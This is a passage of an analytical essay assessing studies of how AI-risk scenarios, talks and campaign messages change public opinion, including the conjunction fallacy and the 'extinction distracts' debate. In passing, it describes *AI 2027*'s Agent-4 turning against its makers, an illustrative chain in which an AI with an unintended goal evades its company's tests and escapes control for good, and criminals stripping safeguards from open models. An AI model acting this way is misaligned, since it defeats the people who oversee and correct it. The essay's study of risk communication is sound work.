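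A story can also reduce psychological distance by making an event feel nearer in time or place, more likely, or more relevant to the reader's own life. We tend to think about remote events in general terms and about close ones in detail. *AI 2027* makes its events feel closer in time by dating each one to a month, but most of them happen in the offices of a technology company and two governments. Denise might find the dates alarming but see nothing in the story about a pharmacy in Ohio. A version for her could begin on the morning the wholesaler's ordering system sends no insulin and nobody there can override it.

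People may come to feel differently about a subject without changing their opinion of what to do, so making a risk feel closer may not increase support for policies against it as much as communicators hope. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to turn comments from a dispute over school boundaries into first-person stories. In a controlled experiment, stories based on people's experiences earned more respect and trust than stories based on their opinions, but readers' positions on diversity in education did not change.

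### Stories about the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test of both steps. It uses a web program of the same name that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. One AI agent then writes an opening in which the event reaches her, a second predicts how it would affect her, and a third arranges this into a plot. She continues the story herself for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, a fourth agent suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

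The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to American science funding. One group used the program to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Another group read an existing story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third group used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, which tested whether the writing alone has an effect. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack against satellites. It had the same three conditions, except that the existing story came from a NATO workshop. All participants were recruited online.

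The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.54 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 70% of the other group, compared with 54% for an effect of 0.10. The last column, which is not in the study, is the second column of numbers minus the first.

| | Personal story compared with fixed story | Personal story compared with unrelated writing | Fixed story compared with unrelated writing |
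|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 | about 0.44 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) | about −0.06 |
| Satellites: how close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 | about 0.52 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 | about 0.13 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they substantially changed attitudes only on satellites. The last column matters more to scenario writers and filmmakers, because they give everyone the same story. The fixed stories made the risks feel roughly half a standard deviation closer and hardly changed policy attitudes.

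Some of the increase in closeness was almost guaranteed, because one question asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding would affect them personally, and the first group had just spent six minutes imagining it. The attitude questions were a harder test, but they differed between the experiments. The science funding experiment had only two, and one asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, which a story about future cuts was unlikely to change. The satellite experiment had seven, including some on spending and on voting against politicians who cut the budget. Part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.67 may therefore come from better questions.

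Ashkinaze and colleagues think the main reason is that people had already made up their minds about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on it. In the science experiment, the stories had almost no effect on the attitudes of participants who knew the subject fairly well. Among those who knew little, attitudes rose by 0.32 compared with the fixed story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing.

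It is hard to say which of the two subjects AI risk resembles. By late 2026 it was constantly in the news, like science funding, and most people had heard of it, but opinions had not clearly hardened along party lines. A test in 2023 might have found larger effects than one would today.

Participants' complaints are also useful to anyone who writes about AI. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible. One person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem, but others didn't believe it. About one in six complaints was that the stories showed a disrupted day without explaining how the attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. A story about missing insulin could have the same fault, leaving Denise frightened of AI but no better informed about what an outside audit of an AI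 company would do.

### An hour at Harvard

*The As-If Machine* does not cover AI risk, and the study that addresses AI risk most directly has no comparison group. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superintelligence he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

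In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 89 of the roughly 180 people at the event answered the same anonymous questions before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies developed it largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it.

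| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | none | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | none | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimate are two people, too few to conclude that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. The abstract emphasises that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds like a larger change than 6 points. People ticked one of seven ranges, so the median rises by 20 points once enough of them move from the 40–60% range to the next one.

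Kestin and Soares calculate that their result, 29 rises and six falls, is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation. The calculation does not identify what caused the rises, because it would come out the same if people had moved for some reason other than the argument.

The estimates could have risen for several reasons other than what Soares and Kestin said. Someone who has just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel that a higher number is expected, even in an anonymous poll. Someone else may have ticked a box quickly at the start and chosen more carefully the second time, which could have happened after a talk on any subject. Suppose Kestin had also surveyed people at a lecture on black holes that evening, and their estimates of AI risk had risen by 2 points. Then only about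 4 of the 6 points would be due to what Soares and Kestin said. Without a second group, nobody can tell how much of the rise the talk caused. The survey at least avoids the main weakness of the fortnight-long surveys around *The Day After*, since little news can reach an audience during an hour in a lecture hall.

The finding that newcomers were easier to persuade also has a problem. Participants reported how much they had known beforehand only after the talk. People who were surprised by the talk may have decided, looking back, that they had known very little, and this alone would make "newcomers" look easier to persuade. The survey could easily have included this question before the talk.

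The audience also chose to come to a lecture with "everyone dies" in the title. Even if the event did persuade these 89 people, it might have annoyed or bored a random group of voters. Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin, his co-author on the study, chaired the conversation. They disclose all this and published a recording of the event. Still, it would be better if the people who wanted to persuade the audience had not also measured whether they succeeded.

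### Essays, experts and forecasters

Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, ran a study with a comparison group in 2016. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how he asked roughly three thousand readers of his blog to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. This is nearly as good as assigning the essays at random, since the digit has nothing to do with anyone's views on AI. Four of the essays argued that advanced AI was dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

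Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. All four AI essays did better than the placebo, with no clear difference between them, although they varied considerably in length and style. About two thirds of the effect remained after a month. Although the change was small, this is some of the best evidence that reading about AI risk changes anyone's mind.

Even this may be too generous. The participants already liked Alexander's writing, and 60% of them knew the debate fairly well. A commenter pointed out that readers could easily tell whether they had the real essay or the placebo, so some may have answered agreeably without being persuaded. According to another commenter, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. If the readers who lost interest in AI tended to skip the second survey, the two-thirds figure is too high.

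*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which AI systems argued with people about political issues. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of AI. People in a conversation can raise their own objections, as British parliamentarians do when ControlAI briefs them, but nobody has tested whether briefings by humans are also more persuasive than written messages.

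AI researchers seem to be harder to persuade than Alexander's readers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, 111 of whom responded. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an explanation of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or an ordinary *WIRED* article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Field chose the Aschenbrenner extract as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

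Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance. The vivid scenario had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible. When Field asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This study could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 300 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. By the same calculation, groups of 22 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 or more, which is larger than any effect the As-If Machine had on attitudes. Asking each expert the same questions twice makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to make up for the small groups.

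Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research, a conclusion close to the deficit model. Of the experts he surveyed, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation is weak (−0.23, which means that knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in views), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample also included safety researchers from the fellowship where Field did the study. When his experiment gave experts some of the missing information, their views hardly changed.

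A much longer attempt at persuasion, a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, produced a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how 169 participants, including specialists on various dangers and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The hope was that the two groups would converge as experts contributed knowledge and superforecasters good judgement, but Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that they didn't. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

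The tournament had no comparison group either, and its participants argued with each other rather than hearing only one side. But they had months, an incentive to be right and access to the opposing arguments, which is more than a documentary can offer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate, so this evidence has not settled their disagreement.

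Together, these studies suggest that people who have already thought about a subject are harder to persuade than newcomers, though Alexander found no clear difference between the two groups. If the pattern is real, the first good explanation of AI risk someone hears may matter more than later ones, and the public would be harder for campaigns to persuade in 2026 than it was in 2023.

### Do killer robots in films count?

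People have usually seen *The Terminator* before they hear such an explanation. Some supporters of autonomous weapons say that films cause public opposition to them, and that campaigners exploit this by calling the weapons "killer robots". The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the claim in 2018 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain in Good Authority, a political science publication.

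One survey experiment on autonomous weapons varied whether the question called them "killer robots". It also asked everyone which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half were asked this before the questions on weapons, so that robots would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first.

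The experiment randomly assigned who was reminded of science fiction films, but participants had chosen for themselves how much science fiction to watch. People who watch a lot of it may differ from others in age, politics or interest in technology, and any of these could explain their views. A short list of film titles is also a much weaker stimulus than a film. The experiment therefore shows that campaigners gained little from the name "killer robots", but it doesn't show how two hours of *The Terminator* or seven minutes of *Slaughterbots* would affect someone who had never seen either.

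Information about why the weapons might be needed had more effect than their name. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. Many of the Americans who opposed the weapons in principle were evidently weighing their objections against the need for them. The same may be true of slowing down AI. A voter can find the case for a pause convincing until somebody brings up China, which several members of Congress did in 2025.

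### Extinction, or jobs and children?

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about what to tell the public first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and the others work at a campaign agency and the Centre for Future Generations. They take existential risk seriously but think that talking about it does not mobilise people.

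They offer three psychological explanations. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. And people engage with what they can relate to their own lives, which is easier with a lonely teenager than with a superintelligence. The first explanation is less certain than it sounds, because a large replication project failed to reproduce one of the best-known findings about reminders of death. The third has good support, but *The As-If Machine* suggests another way to act on it. Nobody in that study had experienced a satellite attack, yet a few minutes of writing made one feel close. A campaigner might therefore keep the catastrophic risk but change whose life the story is about.

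Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, which they often do when they can.

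Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which scored similarly to one another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among older people and Trump voters. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

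This is the best evidence for starting with nearer harms, but it measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages persuade them. Denise had to rate some messages as more compelling than others even if all 18 would have made her sign a petition, or none would have. She might choose the message about jobs every time and then vote on the cost of her mother's nursing home. Nobody in the study signed anything or wrote to a representative. The study also tested only three messages per theme, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Without one low-scoring message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have been average.

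Events provide some support for the same side. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly searched for "AI regulation" online after the 2023 statement on extinction or other famous warnings. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In November 2026 voters restricted data centres, a nearby and visible grievance, while few of those who expected extinction treated AI as a voting issue. In focus groups for the Seismic Foundation, however, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected this with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

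None of the 18 messages covers fraud, though campaigners often suggest it as another familiar topic to start with. A message about scams might do well, but this is a guess based on a September 2026 poll in which more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone.

The best evidence for leading with extinction is that people respond to it. The four essays that raised concern among Alexander's readers were all about catastrophic risk, and they were compared with a placebo, which gives stronger evidence of persuasion than comparing messages with each other. Hoes and Gilardi found that such warnings left concern about present harms intact, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). ControlAI, which opens its briefings with the 2023 sentence on extinction, has collected 125 politicians' signatures, but it hasn't tested that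 opening against another, such as jobs, so we can't tell whether the sentence helped.

Someone who fears extinction but talks only about jobs is hiding her main reason, and listeners may resent this when they find out. She may also win policies that do nothing to prevent extinction. Voters angry about lost jobs could reasonably demand retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would restrain a company building superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues expect instead that pressure over everyday harms will make AI a more important issue and so create demand for rules on the severe risks too.

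The disagreement is about whether concern about one harm leads people to support policies against another, and an experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, extinction, or something else, then ask them all how much they support job retraining and outside audits of the most advanced models. If the jobs message raised support for audits as much as the extinction message did, campaigners would lose little by starting with jobs. If it raised support only for retraining, starting with jobs would not help them win support for audits.

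Both sides may also be right about different audiences. A voter gives a campaign a few seconds and has to care enough to act, while a legislator who has agreed to a 45-minute meeting can follow an unfamiliar argument and ask how it would work. So far, each side has collected most of its evidence from the audience that suits its approach.

### Lasting effects, priorities and politicians

Most of these studies stopped measuring within an hour of the message.

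| Study | Comparison group chosen by chance | Last measurement | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Yes | Straight afterwards | Closeness and policy views, on subjects other than AI |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | Straight afterwards | Probability, confidence and priority |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | During the survey | Which messages people preferred |
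| Field | Yes, but very small | Straight afterwards | Agreement with nine statements |
| Slate Star Codex | Nearly, by date of birth | After a month | Concern |
| Good Authority | Yes, for wording and reminders | During the survey | Views on autonomous weapons |

Of these experiments, only Alexander's had a follow-up, which ended after a month. Elections and bills take much longer. If a third of the effect disappears every month, less than 1% is left after a year. The loss may well slow, as forgetting often does, but nobody has checked at six months or a year. A film that opens in March could persuade many people and still have no effect on a vote in November.

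We know even less about whether experiments change how much priority people give AI risk over other issues. The Harvard survey asked people whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction a global priority. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, but people did not have to rank AI against anything else they cared about. The satellite experiment came closer to testing priority. Some of its questions asked whether people would vote against a politician who cut the budget for satellite security, and scores on these rose by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the fixed story. But a participant who has just imagined an evening without card payments can easily promise her vote when no other issue is competing for it. An experiment on AI could ask people to choose their two most important issues from a long list, as The Argument's poll did, and ask again shortly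 before an election.

One large experiment has tested messages about AI on politicians, and it measured their attention. In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024), and another was about competition with China.

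Compared with the plain emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, and the gap between the two could be due to chance. Emails about ethics did as well as those about economic and technological competition, among both Republicans and Democrats. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond. But engagement meant only that someone in the office, who may have been an aide, clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. A 34% increase is also modest if few offices responded to the plain emails. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and its stories were about harms and rivalries that legislators already knew something about.

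Still, the experiment showed that researchers can randomly assign politicians to different messages and that thousands of offices can take part. Nobody has repeated it with a warning about loss of control, or later checked what the legislators believed and how they voted.

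## Can vivid scenarios mislead?

Persuasion experiments measure whether people change their minds, but a false story can change minds as easily as a true one. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* more worried may have learned something about AI, or may just be reacting to a gripping story. Some critics would object to such scenarios even if every detail turned out to be right, because they think stories about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming, or frighten governments into an AI race.

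### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group's estimate should have been lower, because relations could also break down without an invasion. But it averaged 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

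They called this error the conjunction fallacy, and readers of *AI 2027* can make it too. The invasion makes the breakdown easier to believe because it supplies a cause, and a motive can have the same effect. In another of their experiments, students ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions about a secretive businessman. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the option said that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure was 50%, even though this version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. *AI 2027* likewise explains at length why Agent-4 would turn against its makers. The explanation may be correct, but it would probably make the story more convincing even if it were wrong.

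The forecasters in Istanbul have a partial defence, because nobody saw both questions and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger the first group had overlooked. In that case the first group made the mistake, and should have answered at least 0.47%. A scenario writer could say that reminding people of overlooked dangers is the purpose of a scenario. But people also rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone when they see the options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner called Peter, and 76% thought he was more likely to run a fast second half *and* finish the mile in under four minutes than to do one of those things.

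A worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a story about AI has five steps:

1. A company automates its AI research.
2. The resulting system has a goal that nobody intended.
3. The company's tests miss this.
4. The company keeps using the system because a rival is close behind.
5. The system escapes control for good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it would be about 11%. A reader who finds every step likely may still feel that the whole story is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests asking how many details a favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

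In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares roughly one link at a time, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. This is a sensible way to test a chain of claims. But El Louadi describes both works as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although *AI 2027* has an ending in which humanity survives. A story that gives no probabilities is easy to misread in this way.

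### Many routes to the same outcome

The 33% in the example is the chance of only one story, and people could lose control of AI in other ways. Criminals might remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, or an army might give an unreliable system too much authority. If three unrelated stories each had a 33% chance, the chance that none happened would be 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one would be about 70%.

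Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who judge by scenarios overrate a chain of likely steps because it is easy to picture. Such people consider it more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Someone could therefore finish *AI 2027* with too much confidence in its plot and too little concern about loss of control in general.

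However, the 70% depends on the routes being unrelated, which is doubtful. All three might require AI far more capable than today's, in which case stalled progress would block them all. The table shows how the example changes when the three routes share some of their five steps.

| Steps that the three routes share | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The first | 64% |
| The first three | 49% |
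| All five | 33% |

A frightening near miss on one route to disaster could lead governments to pass rules that make the other routes less likely. A writer can always think of another route, so a long list proves little unless someone has examined each one as sceptically as the first.

### What imagining futures did to experts

Scenario consultants say their exercises reduce overconfidence by making clients imagine futures they would otherwise dismiss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* by having political experts work through detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and their average total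 for Canada was 158%.

The experts had also become less accurate, because they raised their estimates for things that did not happen. The exercise most misled open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", when they were forecasting in their own specialty. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory, but here the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities and kept their original estimates.

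An official who studies the Centre for Future Generations' five AI scenarios could make the same mistake. If each one is so vivid that she gives it a 40% probability, her total is 200%, and she may not notice because the scenarios come without probabilities. She can correct this by writing down her probability for each scenario and for "none of these", then adjusting the numbers until they add up to 100%.

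Many scenario planners would reply that she should not be assigning probabilities at all. *Comparing Political Futures* explains that scenario planners claim to offer several possible futures, not a forecast. On this view, the purpose of scenarios is preparation, and Herman Kahn, who wrote them about nuclear war, said that they give people "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) adds that the usual way of ranking risks fails for very unlikely disasters, because planners round the probability down to zero and stop thinking about them.

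Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, defends judging scenarios by plausibility rather than probability. He draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to a fixed total. An official could say that neither a plateau in AI progress nor a loss of control would surprise her much, without the inconsistency of Tetlock's 158% total.

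The planners' answer, that a scenario is only an aid to planning, works well for RAND Europe's cabinet exercise. A government needs to know who can declare a national crisis whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%, and finding out costs little. The answer works less well for expensive measures. A minister who can afford either AI model testers or retraining for displaced workers, but not both, has to decide which danger is more likely, even if neither would be surprising. Preparing for one vivid future can also leave a country unready for another, as when British planners prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. The answer also does little to help a film viewer who wants to know whether the disaster on screen is likely.

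### The case that extinction distracts

Critics who consider talk of extinction a distraction point to people who need help now because AI has already harmed them, such as a man arrested because software misread his face or a girl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her. They argue that attention, research money and legislative time are limited, so spending them on superintelligence leaves less for these people. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, want policy to rest on solid research and to concentrate on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others (Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*). In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article that discusses the editorial, sums up the obvious reply that a bigger possible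 disaster deserves attention at a lower probability.

The critics also think the distraction suits AI companies. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) points out that executives began calling for a slowdown in September 2026 just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She does not claim to know whether the executives are sincere, but she argues that a debate about future machines is convenient for them either way because it lets them avoid questions about existing ones.

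The most striking example supporting the objection is a near miss between the United States and China. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed this on 18 September, during the alarm over the Anthropic insiders' warnings. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that hardly anyone seemed to care, because politicians and the media were preoccupied with whether rogue AI would end humanity.

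This case supports a narrower conclusion than the general objection. People who worry about extinction want to prevent wars between nuclear powers, but they may have missed this one because films and scenarios had led them to expect an AI with its own goals, not a person trusting a system that was wrong. A wider range of disaster stories might have helped more than fewer stories.

### Testing for distraction

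Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether headlines about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of writing consistent across topics.

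Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (could be chance) |
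| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Immediate harm would have a great impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

"Could be chance" here takes into account that Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, a few of which would look significant by luck. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after this correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI *more* capable of immediate harm. With or without the headlines, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

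These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Whether they answer the critics depends on whose attention the critics mean. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a newspaper editor with one front page or a senator with five minutes for questions can give more attention to one danger only by giving less to the other. The critics are mainly worried about people in such positions, and none of the three experiments included them as a group.

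The ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about as high as that of immediate ones. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software, so many participants may have used the scale to express general concern. Each participant also saw only five headlines, while a public debate can last for months. Hoes describes the finding modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

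Researchers could measure legislators' attention directly by counting the minutes that congressional hearings on AI gave to fraud, discrimination, chatbots and loss of control before and after the warnings of September 2026. The critics would have some evidence if time spent on loss of control replaced time spent on the other subjects, but not if Congress simply held more hearings. The June 2025 hearing slightly supports the second possibility, because Representative Krishnamoorthi raised both a rogue AI army and a harmful therapy chatbot.

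Some remedies also serve both sides. Cheng (2026) argues in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* that the extinction debate misses the need for somebody to oversee the companies that build AI models. Outside audits would provide some of that oversight, and many people who fear extinction want them too. The two sides conflict more when remedies compete, for example if a government must choose between hiring people to test for loss of control and hiring people to investigate discrimination.

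### Fear needs something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some much more alarming than others. The more alarming leaflets changed attitudes but made little difference to who got vaccinated. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28% of them got the vaccine, compared with 3% of those who received only the warning.

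Kim Witte later explained such results with a two-stage theory. People first judge whether a threat is serious and relevant to them. If they decide it is both, they ask whether they can do anything that would help. Those who think they can try to reduce the danger. The others try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the experts exaggerate.

Reviews agree that frightening messages work better when people are offered a useful action, but differ on whether the messages work without one. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined 127 papers and found that frightening messages had a modest effect on average, worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action would help, and did not backfire under any condition the team examined. A stricter review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues in 2013 used only experiments that varied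 both the threat and people's belief that they could act. In those experiments, threats changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something effective.

This research may not transfer well to AI. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, even if nobody else does. If Denise writes to her representative about auditing AI companies, her letter achieves little unless many others write too. To think it worth writing, she has to believe that others will act and that the proposed law would work. A film can give her a telephone number and the name of a bill, but giving her that confidence is harder. After *The Day After* aired, people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but more willing to try, so feeling helpless does not always lead to fatalism.

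The same research suggests why a warning about AI might lead a politician to support a race. A member of Congress who fears superintelligence can vote for data centres this week, and may well believe that an American lead would make the country safer. A treaty needs years of negotiation and China's consent. Like a good health recommendation, building faster is specific, available and seemingly effective, even if it increases the danger. Dusty Johnson may have been reacting in this way when he said that the testimony had scared his colleagues and then asked where to put the data centres. Someone who wants restraint would need to offer him something equally concrete, such as money for the technology to verify a treaty.

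In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down persuaded the White House that it was critical to the nation's survival by insisting that human-level AI was close. He thinks this explains, "perhaps in part", why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was so aggressive when Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth then made a deal with OpenAI. Marcus's account is plausible, but armed forces usually want any technology that helps them find targets, so they could want AI without believing any theory of superintelligence.

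President Trump is also a doubtful example of fear leading to a race. In September 2026 he answered the insiders' warnings by saying that any attempt to rein in AI would help China, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". But he also called the AI apocalypse a "hoax", according to Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026), so fear of it can hardly have been his reason for racing. Alarm hasn't turned most Americans into supporters of a race either, since more of them wanted to pause than to carry on in Politico's poll that month. Researchers could test the idea properly by giving one group a disaster story with a Chinese rival and another group the same story without one, then asking both whether America should speed up or slow down.

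### Who chooses which futures people see?

Readers can check a scenario's claims and complain about false ones, but it is much harder for them to notice a future the writers left out. This gives the people who fund, write and appear in scenarios some power over what the public considers possible, even if everything they present is accurate.

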